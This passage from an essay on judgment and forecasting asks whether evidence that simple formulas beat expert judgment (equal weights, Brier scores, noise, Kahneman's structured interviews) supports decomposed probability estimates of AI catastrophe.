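This pattern strengthens the case for using formulas without outcome data. Equal weights compare better with fitted ones as the number of past cases falls, so they would plausibly still be worth using with none. The models of the judges seem less useful. Their weights came from experts but did about as well as random weights in the first two rows, and much worse in the fourth. In these data the experts contributed the list of factors and the direction of each one, but their judgment of which factors mattered most added little.

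*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) gives a more recent example from finance. In the 1950s, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best mixture of investments from their past returns. A 2009 paper by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared such calculations with putting an equal share into each asset. They estimated that with 50 assets, an analyst would need about five centuries of data before the calculated shares reliably did better. Harford describes equal weighting as a strong baseline, but he notes that much of the expertise lies in choosing the variables, since an equally simple formula with irrelevant variables would be useless.

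### Why adding works

The success of equal weights follows from a short piece of algebra. Suppose k predictors and an outcome are all scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the covariance between any two of them equals their correlation. Let v be the average validity of the predictors and r their average correlation with one another.

The covariance between the sum of the predictors and the outcome is the total of the separate validities, kv. The variance of the sum has two sources. Each predictor contributes its own variance of 1, for a total of k, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the outcome's standard deviation is 1, so:

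validity of the sum = kv / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

If three predictors each have a validity of .3 and correlate .2 with one another, their sum has a validity of 0.9 / √(3 + 1.2), or about .44. The sum predicts better than any one of them because their errors partly cancel. Its validity would be .52 if the predictors were uncorrelated, and it would stay at .3 if they were perfectly correlated, because they would then be the same predictor.

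The same equation explains why equal weights must predict better than randomly weighted formulas do on average. Averaging thousands of random formulas evens out their weights, so the result is in effect the equal-weight formula. An average of several valid predictors is more valid than those predictors are on average.

The exact weights matter little. In the example with three predictors, equal weights are the best possible. If someone instead uses weights of 1, 2 and 3, the covariance with the outcome becomes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and the variance of the sum becomes 18.4, so the validity is 1.8 / √18.4, or .42, which is only .02 lower than with equal weights. Dawes gives a more general example. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80. If X and Y correlate .5, the two sums correlate .93.

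Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much accuracy is lost on average by using equal weights instead of the correct ones. He assumed that the predictors are uncorrelated, that each correct weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between .25 and .75, and that every predictor is given a weight of .5. He gives the expected loss as k/96 of the variation in the outcome, where k is the number of predictors, but his integral omits a division by the width of the interval, and the correct figure is k/48. With three predictors, the correct weights would explain 81% of the variation on average and equal weights would explain 75%, a loss of about 6 percentage points. The correction doesn't change Wainer's conclusion that equal weights lose little accuracy.

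One condition of the algebra, which Wainer and Dawes both state, is that whoever builds the formula must know whether each predictor raises or lowers the chance of success. If, in the example above, someone believes the third predictor raises the chance when it actually lowers it, that predictor's validity in the sum is −.3, its correlations with the other two are −.2, and the validity of the sum drops from .44 to 0.3 / √2.6, or .19. A mistake about direction reduces validity far more than a mistake about weight, and Wainer advises leaving out any predictor whose direction is unknown.

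The direction must also stay the same whatever values the other predictors take. Dawes calls this a conditionally monotone relationship. For example, a high score on the schizophrenia scale of a personality test makes psychosis more likely whatever the patient's other scores. Adding up predictors works less well if one of them is reassuring in one setting and alarming in another.

Finally, the predictors need a common scale. GRE scores for serious applicants ran from 500 to 800, and grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0. Adding the raw scores of Dawes's two applicants gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the applicant with the higher test score ranks first and the grades have no effect. Burgess had avoided this problem by scoring each factor 0 or 1.

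### The value of being consistent

Random weights contain no insight about which factors matter most, so when they beat an expert, the advantage must come from applying one rule to everybody. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this with the records of a management consulting firm. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, a financial services provider and a food retailer. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and judgment, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

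Yu and Kuncel ran two simulations that combined the psychologists' seven ratings using random weights. In one, they drew a single set of weights and applied it to every candidate, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge who weighs things differently from one person to the next. The formulas with fixed random weights reliably predicted job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings. In two of the three data sets, the psychologists did about as well as the formulas whose weights changed with every candidate. In the third, the psychologists did about as well as the worse-performing formulas with fixed weights.

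Of these studies, Yu and Kuncel's is the closest to an estimate built from parts. The same expert judged the parts and the whole, and a rule that combined the parts, with weights set without outcome data, predicted better than the expert's overall view. But the formulas did well because they treated hundreds of candidates alike. A forecaster who makes one estimate of one event has no other cases to treat alike, although her answer might still differ from one day to the next, or from that of a colleague with the same beliefs. Yu and Kuncel recommend either decision systems that enforce consistency or averaging the judgments of several experts.

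### Outcomes that nobody can measure

In all these studies the researchers ignored the outcomes when setting the weights and then used them to score the results. Dawes also considered cases where scoring is impossible. Suppose an admissions committee wants students who will achieve what he called "professional self-actualization". He had no precise definition of it, and no one could assess it until at least twenty years after the students finished their doctorates. Still, he thought it very probably goes with intelligence, past accomplishment and a talent for impressing colleagues. An applicant's GRE scores, grades and letters of recommendation provide measures of these. Dawes argued that a committee that can't run a regression could combine the measures with an improper model instead of weighing them by intuition.

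Wainer similarly claims, in a single sentence and without evidence, that adding up predictors works well even when there is no operational criterion. As an application, he cites his own equal-weight formula for predicting how senators would vote in Richard Nixon's impeachment trial. Nixon resigned in August 1974, before the trial could take place, so nobody could compare the forecast with a verdict.

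Critics told Dawes that formulas might do worse on important long-term outcomes than on first-year grades. He agreed that they might, but said nobody had given a reason to expect it. The distant future is harder to predict by any method. Since judgment already does worse than the formula over short periods, it could do better over long ones only if the formula's accuracy fell much faster. He called the objection an "argument from a vacuum" and said his opponents had had 25 years to produce a counterexample.

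His reply is persuasive for graduate admissions because researchers had already tested the same kinds of measure on the same kind of student, and the new question differs only in that the outcome comes later. A forecaster of AI catastrophe doesn't have a rule that has already worked on an earlier outcome of the same kind.

One of Dawes's examples of a formula in use is a decision about police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

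Two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, separated the questions. They asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do, and arrived at three measures: how likely it was to stop someone from returning fire, to cause serious injury, and to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each measure should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet that scored best had more stopping power than the standard one, and was less likely to injure than either the standard one or the one the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

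Dawes presents this as a success, and it did settle a public dispute, but the evidence he reports is that people accepted the choice. He doesn't compare injuries or officers' safety before and after the change, so his account doesn't show whether the new bullet performed as the experts' ratings implied.

The equal weights also mattered less than the story suggests. The chosen bullet was better than the standard one on every measure, so it would have scored higher with any positive weights. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight. Most of the benefit probably came from asking the experts to rate every bullet on the same measures. The weights reflected how much the city cared about officers' safety compared with the danger to other people. No later record of shootings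 could show that those weights were correct, whereas a probability of catastrophe is a claim about what will happen.

Dawes had a similar experience at the University of Oregon. In 1970 he suggested that a committee use a point system to divide fellowship cuts among departments, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, having found it politically and ethically impossible to cut fellowships by intuition. Again, a system was accepted without any outcome to compare it with.

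Elsewhere Dawes relies on outcomes, even for a formula he proposed over drinks. It predicts how well a couple gets on by subtracting the rate of fighting from the rate of lovemaking. He and a colleague tried it on records from 42 couples. Of the 30 who called themselves happy, 28 made love at least as often as they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. Later samples in Oregon, Missouri and Texas supported the result. Dawes didn't need to fit the formula to data, but without the couples' ratings of their own happiness it would have been only a guess.

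Dawes also valued formulas because they show people how little they can predict. A dean once dismissed a formula with a validity of .4, compared with .2 for the admissions committee, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that the dean was wrong to assume someone could predict the rest. But a formula shows how much to trust its predictions only when someone has checked it against outcomes.

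### Applying the argument to AI

The closest use of this literature in recent AI research is for a different task, assessing the answers of AI systems. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, cite Meehl, Dawes and Grove to support their view that expertise is most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures. They interview experts about how they assess answers, write down the standards the experts share, and build automated judges that apply them. They tried the method on AI reporting of news. When two experts used the standards to rate neutrality, their agreement was .72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Goldfarb and colleagues measured the automated judges by how well they matched the experts' consensus. This shows that the method can reproduce expert opinion consistently, but not that the opinion is right.

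People who build explicit models of AI catastrophe usually defend them on the grounds that critics can see a model's assumptions and that two people who disagree can find the step they disagree about. Nobody seems to have published the argument that Dawes's results imply such a model's output is more accurate than an expert's overall impression, so this section has to reconstruct it.

The strongest form of the argument starts with a researcher who has spent years on AI safety and knows many things that bear on the chance of catastrophe. Like Einhorn's pathologists, she may notice the right things and still combine them badly when she asks herself for a single number. A rule would combine them consistently, and Dawes showed that a rule can do this well even when nobody has fitted it to outcomes. She also has an advantage over Dawes, because she can use probability theory to combine the probabilities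 of successive steps and doesn't have to guess any weights. Anyone who prefers her overall impression should explain why holistic judgment would do better than a rule when there are no outcomes to check, given that it rarely has when researchers could check.

This is a reasonable ground for trying a formula, but the analogy is weak because the inputs differ. Dawes's inputs were test scores, grades, counts of arguments and ratings of things people had observed, while the forecaster's inputs are themselves predictions. To say that an AI system would have a 10% chance of taking control if somebody built it, she has to weigh in her head the system's likely aims, the safeguards around it and the response of governments. Dawes thought people do this kind of combining badly. Splitting the question into parts still leaves her making a holistic judgment about each part, and the formula only multiplies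 the results.

She could go further and build each part from simpler factors, as an admissions formula does, but then she would need to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. Researchers could set these directions in the psychiatric study because the personality test's scales already measured how closely a person's answers resembled those of patients with known illnesses. In AI, people dispute some of the directions. For example, releasing a capable system early might raise the risk by putting it in more hands, or lower it by exposing faults while they are still manageable. Without outcome data, she couldn't tell if she had a direction wrong.

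The ellipse experiment doesn't help the case, although a simple sum stood in there for a rule made of products. A sum can put ellipses in nearly the right order without giving the value of any of them. Validity measures whether a formula puts cases in the right order, and Dawes defended this measure because most social decisions involve choosing the best from a set.

Averaging several judges' ratings is another way to get the benefit of consistency. Goldberg averaged the overall ratings of his 29 psychologists and got a validity of .35, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist. On the same patients, a formula fitted to those averages reached .33 and equal weights reached .34. Neither improved on the average, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. An actuarial formula that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two reached .44, and a regression fitted to the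 diagnoses reached .46. The most accurate psychologist reached .39 and the most accurate model of a psychologist .43, but nobody could have identified either without the diagnoses. A panel of AI researchers could likewise average their overall probabilities without splitting the question into steps, and Goldberg's figures don't show that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps would be more accurate.

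## The case that the finding holds only where outcomes can be counted

People who want to apply Meehl's finding to AI read it as a fact about human beings, who combine evidence badly whether or not anyone checks the answer. Others think formulas do well because of how researchers set up and score the comparisons, so the finding gives no guidance about other kinds of task. Recht makes the clearest argument for this view. His 2025 paper is about medicine, parole and admissions and doesn't discuss AI catastrophe, but it sets out the conditions behind Meehl's result, and a reader can check whether the AI question meets them.

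Recht identifies three conditions under which the finding holds. Each question has a small set of possible outcomes, often just yes or no. The facts about each case are in a form a machine can process. Researchers score the predictions by how well they do on average over many cases. The scoring matters most to Recht, who argues that "the game is up" once both sides accept averages.

### The best forecast for a group of like cases

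Recht's argument comes from decision theory and goes back to Abraham Wald's work in 1945. It starts by grouping people whose recorded facts are the same. If ten parolees have identical records, a rule that uses only the records has to give them all the same probability of violation, even if three go on to violate parole and seven don't.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a violation counts as 1 and no violation as 0. Lower scores are better. If the rule gives every man a probability of 0.3, each of the three violators adds (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, and each of the other seven men adds 0.3², or 0.09. The total is 2.1, so the average score is 0.21.

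No other single probability does better. If p is the stated probability and q is the share of the group who violate, the average score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on the group. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best forecast for a group is its own outcome rate. A population's score is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by their size, so a forecaster gets the best overall score by forecasting each group's own rate.

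An expert whose forecasts vary at random does worse, even if they are right on average. Suppose she says 0.1 or 0.5 for each of the ten men, as if by tossing a coin. Her forecasts average about 0.3, but each one is 0.2 away from the group's rate. This noise adds 0.2², or .04, to her average score, raising it from .21 to about .25.

Varying her forecasts helps if she has a good reason to. If she says 0.5 for the three men who go on to violate and 0.1 for the other seven, her average score is .08, far better than the rule's. To do that, she has to know something that isn't in the records, such as which men have gone back to their old friends. Under Meehl's rules for a fair comparison, the formula would get that fact too. The ten men would then fall into two groups with different rates, and the best forecast for each man would again be his group's rate.

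The choice of score also determines which prediction is best. Under the Brier score, the best prediction for the ten men is 0.3. If researchers count correct yes-or-no predictions instead, the best policy is to predict that nobody will violate, which is right seven times out of ten. If missing a violator counts as ten times worse than a false alarm, the best policy is to predict that everybody will. Anyone who knows the rate and the scoring method can work out the best prediction in each case. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", which is why he describes the contest between clinicians and formulas as rigged.

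### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows in advance how many of the ten men will violate parole. A statistical rule uses the violation rate among earlier men with the same record, which works if the new men resemble them.

Even good records soon run out of exact matches. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, but he had at most 3,000 parolees, so he added up each man's factors and treated men with the same total as alike. He could check this assumption by counting how many men with each total had violated parole.

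An event like an AI catastrophe has no earlier cases. Its rate is the number of times it happened divided by the number of similar cases, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so the derivation doesn't favor a high probability or a low one. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much, because a group with one member has a rate of either 0 or 1, and the best forecast in hindsight would have been complete certainty. Allport similarly wrote that a particular delinquent is either 100% certain to reoffend or 100% certain not to.

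A forecaster can try to get a rate by widening the group. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas Groff collected sets of past events that extinction or takeover caused by superhuman AI might resemble, and used them to set a starting probability. On these figures, AI's expected share of control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough, says it needed subjective judgments and encourages readers to adjust the results by intuition. Burgess also had to decide which men to treat as alike, but he could test his choice against parole outcomes. Nobody can test whether any past events are a good guide to AI takeover. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no suitable group exists.

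Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a skilled forecaster who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17%. The number is useful because hundreds of her earlier forecasts show that she is well calibrated. She has no such record for unprecedented catastrophes, and her success with elections doesn't show that she would predict them equally well.

Time may not provide the missing evidence, because years without disaster count against only some theories that predict one. If a theory implies a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so five such years count modestly against it. But if a theory says that the danger begins only when AI systems reach some ability they don't yet have, the years before then are no evidence against it. Many warnings about AI are of this kind. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*,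 a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that another year without disaster fits a theory that predicts doom as well as one that predicts safety, and so gives no reason to prefer either, but this is true only of some theories.

### Rules that go out of date

Even where a rate exists, it can change. Suppose parole officers start supervising men more closely, and the group's violation rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A rule that still gives 0.3 will average 0.29 on the Brier score, while an expert who notices the change and says 0.5 will average 0.25, now the best possible.

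Recht considers this the most worrying practical problem with statistical prediction, because populations can change faster than people update the rules. Engineers at technology companies call this loss of accuracy staleness, and they constantly retrain their systems to prevent it. Recht says that doctors may use the same risk assessments for decades, although these become ineffective within a few years. He cites a 2014 study of how long clinical guideline recommendations remain valid, which is related but does not directly test risk formulas.

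Dawes and colleagues thought this objection rested on a simple mistake, since people can revise a formula when new results come in. They cite Rubin's 1980 analysis of 82 law schools, which used college grades and an aptitude test to predict students' performance over three years. Rubin moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools. On new data, the adjusted weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. Dawes and colleagues add that clinicians are less able to adjust, because they seldom get such systematic feedback.

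Dawes took the same care with a rule of his own, a cut-off based on grades and test scores. It would have eliminated 55% of the applicants whom the Oregon psychology department's admissions committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. Before relying on the cut-off, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only people who had passed, then secretly included some who had failed but had other strengths. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. The test showed that the rule still agreed with the committee a year later, but not that the committee was right.

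Revising a rule in this way requires a regular supply of new outcomes. AI systems change a lot from year to year, and a forecaster can change her probabilities as she learns about them, but without outcomes she cannot check whether the new estimates are better than the old ones.

### The questions that researchers could study

Recht reports that readers often took Meehl's 1954 book as an argument for getting rid of clinicians. Meehl answered them in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and again in 1986. In Recht's account, he wanted formulas only for multiple-choice questions about simple actions, and thought automating these would make clinicians' work easier. A question about AI catastrophe can be multiple choice, since the event either happens by a certain date or doesn't, but it isn't about a repeated action whose outcome people can check each time.

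A study can compare an expert with a formula only if someone finds out what happened. The 136 studies Grove collected therefore all come from fields where outcomes can be checked, and they don't represent everything people try to predict. If formulas did no better than experts on questions that nobody can check, none of these studies could have shown it.

Critics raised a broader version of this objection, arguing that researchers had not drawn their studies from any well-defined population of prediction problems, so there could always be some field where clinicians do better. Dawes and colleagues replied that nobody had found one, although people had tried. That is a good answer for fields like parole or hiring, where a search could turn up an exception, but it doesn't help with AI catastrophe, where no amount of searching would show which method was better.

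It is hard to say whether studying only fields with recorded outcomes favors experts or formulas. Experts in those fields have the best chance to learn from their mistakes, so if they fall short even there, they might do worse still where they get no feedback. But recorded outcomes also help formulas, even those with equal weights, as the ready-made test scales helped the formula in Goldberg's psychiatric study.

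### Two results that the derivation does not explain

Recht says that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition". Two of the findings don't follow from his definition, and they give some support for applying Meehl's finding more widely.

One is the success of formulas that nobody fitted to outcomes. Recht argues that the statistical rule does well because it uses the group's past rate. Dawes's equal weights did not come from past rates, yet they beat the judges in every comparison he reported. The example of the ten parolees suggests how this can happen. A rule that always gives 0.4 is wrong about the group, but its error averages .22, which still beats the expert's .25, because its constant error is smaller than the error her wavering adds. A rule that always gives 0.7 is just as consistent, but its error averages .37, much worse than the expert's.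 So a rule can work without fitted weights if it is close enough to the truth, but forecasters need outcomes to find out how close it is.

Formulas also often won when the experts had more information. The derivation shows that nobody can beat the group's rate using the same facts, but someone with additional facts can do much better, like the expert who scored .08. Yet formulas beat the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, who had met the prisoners, and Einhorn's pathologists, who had the slides. The scoring method didn't guarantee those results, so they are evidence that people often fail to make good use of what they know. People could well do the same with questions about AI.

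This evidence makes it harder to dismiss Meehl's finding as a product of the scoring. But it doesn't show how large an error a forecaster makes when she chooses and multiplies her own probabilities, and consistency is useful only if that error is small.

### When intuition earns trust

Even if formulas lack support where there are no outcomes, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give reasons to doubt experts' intuition there too. The two psychologists began working together with very different views of experts and expected to disagree.

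Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity, and Meehl's book, which he read in 1955, helped him make sense of it. Gary Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews. They usually thought of only one plan, which they recognised as suitable from more than a decade of experience. They then imagined carrying it out before they acted.

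Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable clues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests show it. Researchers who questioned nurses about particular cases found clues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

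Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. A correct prediction can also look wrong if people act on it. Dawes and colleagues raise the possibility that staff on a psychiatric ward correctly predicted violence and then prevented it. They treat this as speculation, but the same problem could arise with AI, because a warning that leads developers to take effective precautions would look like a false alarm.

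Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert may be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. They say a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. On this reasoning, an AI researcher who is good at predicting the results of next month's experiment may have no skill at predicting whether AI systems will take control of the world. She also can't judge whether she has that skill by how confident she feels, because confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

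Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices in what they call zero-validity environments, where there are practically no useful clues. Their evidence is Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which experienced experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also argue that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have said how. They conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, which goes further than Tetlock's result as they describe it. That result shows that expertise didn't help, but some other method might still find a weak pattern.

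Kahneman and Klein think formulas beat people by a wide margin in two situations. In very predictable environments, people fail through occasional lapses of attention. In environments where the clues are weak, as in parole, hiring and loans, people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. Where there are no valid clues, a formula has nothing to use consistently, so it will do no better than the expert. Nobody knows whether there are weak clues to an AI catastrophe, as there are in parole decisions, or none, as with share prices.

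Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using an algorithm in place of human judgment. The conditions come from the researchers most sceptical of algorithms, but Kahneman, who usually favours algorithms, accepts them. The table compares Burgess's parole tally with an estimate of AI catastrophe on each condition.

| Condition | Burgess's parole tally | An estimate of AI catastrophe |
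|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | He could check his factors against parole records | Experts disagree about the list, and about the direction of some factors |
| A reliable, measurable criterion | Violation of parole | Forecasters can define one, but the event has never happened |
| A body of similar cases | Up to 3,000 men | None |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Adding up 21 marks costs little | Multiplying a few probabilities costs little |
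| Little chance that changing conditions will make the rule obsolete | Uncertain, but new parole records would reveal a problem | High chance, since AI systems change quickly |

Only the condition about cost clearly favors the AI estimate. But the conditions apply to algorithms that replace human judgment, and a forecaster who multiplies her own probabilities still relies on judgment for every input. She might reasonably hold her method to weaker conditions than Kahneman and Klein's, but then she can't cite the record of formulas that met theirs to support it.

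### If every case is unique

Bradford Hill's reply to the claim that every patient is unique also weakens the case for trusting experts when data are lacking. In 1952 he noted that doctors choose a treatment by what they have seen happen before, even if only in two or three patients, so they too are generalising from past cases. Dawes and colleagues make a similar observation about experts who claim to judge purely by intuition but defend their judgments by citing their experience with similar people.

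The same applies to a researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is too novel for any formula, but whose overall impression is a 15% chance. If she bases that impression on earlier technologies, accidents or conflicts, she thinks those cases are similar enough to learn from, and someone could list and count them. If no past case is similar enough, past cases don't support her impression either. She could say she is reasoning from an understanding of how AI systems work, as an engineer can predict that a new bridge design will collapse before anyone has built it. But engineers trust their theories because they have tested them on many other structures, and a theory of how AI systems seek power would need comparable tests.

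Recht reaches the same conclusion. If new cases turn out completely differently from past ones, he writes, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck".

Recht wants to leave room for human judgment. Princeton University Press describes his later book, *The Irrational Decision* (2026), as an account of why human problems need solutions "rooted in human intuition, morality, and judgment". In the 2025 paper, he argues that professionals who constantly defer to software may lose their skills, that a doctor or judge can consider benefits the scoring leaves out, and that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. These reasons have little to do with accuracy. They support letting a judge depart from a risk score when sentencing someone, but they don't show that a person's overall impression of the chance of AI catastrophe is accurate.

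The forecaster in the earlier example had a decomposed estimate of 4% and an overall impression of 15%. Recht's argument removes one reason to prefer the 4%, which was that formulas have usually done better. It doesn't give her a reason to prefer the 15%, because nobody can check that number either. If she still wants to give a probability, she has to defend it some other way.

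## The case for decomposed numbers as a discipline rather than a forecast

She could defend the 4% without claiming that it is accurate. Splitting a judgment into parts and scoring each one may make forecasters more consistent, and it lets critics see which number they disagree with. Both benefits hold even if no one ever learns whether 4% was a good estimate.

Kahneman worked out much of the reasoning behind this defence, though for business and hiring decisions rather than AI. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), which he wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposes a procedure for reducing inconsistency in judgment. *Noise* (2021), his book with Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains why such inconsistency is harmful.

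### Noise and the error equation

Noise, the unwanted variation that Goldberg's models of psychologists removed, occurs in many professions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters separately set prices for the same five invented customers. Two underwriters' prices for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the underwriters and their managers had expected. In a study of 208 criminal judges, the average recommendation for one invented case was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years.

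To see what noise costs, suppose five engineers estimate how long a repair will take, and it takes 20 days. They say 18, 22, 24, 26 and 30. Their average is 24, so as a group they are four days too high, and this shared error is the bias. The noise is the standard deviation of the estimates around their own average, which here also happens to be four days. The squared errors are 4, 4, 16, 36 and 100, and their mean is 32:

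mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 4² + 4² = 32

The equation always holds. Each engineer's error is the bias plus that engineer's difference from the group average. Squaring this sum gives the squared bias, the squared difference and a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the group because differences from an average add up to zero.

The table shows what happens if the engineers change their method.

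| Estimates (the repair takes 20 days) | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 22, 24, 26, 30 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 21, 23, 24, 25, 27 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 24 from everyone | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 from everyone | −12 | 0 | 144 |

Halving the noise reduces the error by 12, whatever the bias. If the repair had taken 14 days, the bias would have been 10 and the error would have fallen from 116 to 104. The engineer who moves from 22 to 23 ends up further from the truth, but the group does better on average.

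Noise can also be measured when nobody knows the right answer. The first five estimates scatter by four days whether the repair takes 20 days or 14. A researcher could ask one group of people for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, ask a similar group to judge the steps, and see which method produces less scatter, without waiting for the outcome. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also apply the idea of noise to one-off judgments. A person who makes a single estimate could easily have given a different one on another day, so her estimate contains noise even though nobody can see it.

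The last row of the table shows the limit of this argument. Suppose the engineers adopt a shared checklist that leaves out the wait for spare parts, and they all say eight days. The noise has gone, but the error is more than four times what it was at the start. Someone who could measure only the scatter would think the checklist had worked. A shared list of steps to AI catastrophe could do the same harm if it left out one of the routes, because everyone who used the list would leave out the same one.

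### Kahneman's army interview

Kahneman's belief in separate ratings dates from the mid-1950s, when he was a lieutenant in the Israeli army's psychology branch. The army asked him to design an interview for assessing combat recruits. The existing interviewers were bright and well trained. They talked to each recruit and gave him a single score for how good a soldier they thought he would be, but these scores predicted performance poorly.

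Kahneman had just read Meehl's book. He chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what he called "masculine pride". For each one he wrote factual questions about the recruit's life before enlistment. Interviewers had to rate each trait on a five-point scale before going on to the next, to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression on one trait colours the ratings of the others. According to *Effective Interviewing* (2024), a summary of Kahneman's account, he told the interviewers their job was to provide reliable measurements.

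The interviewers were furious. In *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, a podcast interview from the Alliance for Decision Education, Kahneman recalls one of them telling him, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after finishing the six ratings and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

A few months later, the army began to receive reports on the recruits' performance. The average of the six ratings predicted it better than the old interview had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes rating predicted it just as well as the average and added information the average lacked, so the army used both in the final score. Kahneman concluded that intuition is useful if it comes last. In an ordinary interview, people form an impression quickly and spend the remaining time justifying it.

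*Effective Interviewing* describes the new interview as moderately useful and the old one as useless. That improvement doesn't show that splitting the judgment helped, because Kahneman also changed the questions and their order. The comparison between the closed-eyes rating and the average is better controlled, since both come from the same interviewers and the same conversation.

The consulting psychologists whom Yu and Kuncel studied also gave their overall ratings last, and formulas with fixed random weights still predicted better. Giving the overall judgment last may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the judgment will be as accurate as a simple sum.

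### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the army interview into a general procedure for large decisions, such as whether a company should buy a competitor. They call it the mediating assessments protocol. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of the decision, which people complete before anyone judges the whole. The protocol has three rules:

1. Choose a handful of important aspects in advance.
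2. Rate each one on its own evidence, without letting the other ratings influence it.
3. Discuss the overall decision only when all the ratings are complete, unless someone finds a fact that rules the deal out, such as accounting fraud.

In a takeover, the team investigating the target would end each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favors the deal. Board members would review the ratings one at a time, first alone and then together. They would wait until they had reviewed every rating to see them side by side, discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

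A forecaster who judges the steps to an AI catastrophe separately follows part of this procedure, but she departs from it when she multiplies the numbers and accepts the product. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and because the aspects may interact. The board makes a holistic judgment at the end. If the forecaster followed the protocol, she would set aside her early impression of 15%, judge the steps, and then reconsider the whole question with those judgments in front of her. She might then settle on a figure other than 4% or 15%.

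Kahneman was also wary of the kind of number she uses. In an interview with the Alliance for Decision Education, he says that "wherever possible I would avoid judgements of probability". He would rather ask how promising an investment is on a scale from one to seven than how likely it is to succeed, because people find it much easier to rate a quality than to judge a probability. His recommendation therefore supports splitting up a question and delaying the overall judgement, but it gives little support to the probabilities in a decomposed estimate of AI risk.

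There is little evidence so far about how well the protocol works. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a venture capital firm that adopted a version of it. Its partners rate the founders of a new company by comparing them with dozens of founders they already know, and each evaluation adds a name to the list. They say the method saves time and has led to several better decisions, but according to the article the "quantitative effects will take years to assess". Someone judging whether an advanced AI system would seek power has no such list of known cases for comparison.

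### Separate ratings and agreement between judges

Direct experiments have mostly tested whether separate ratings increase agreement among judges. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had refused to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals, on the ground that nobody had compared them with overall ratings using scientific material. In response, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, asked some people at scientific conventions to give each talk one overall rating and others to rate it on five criteria.

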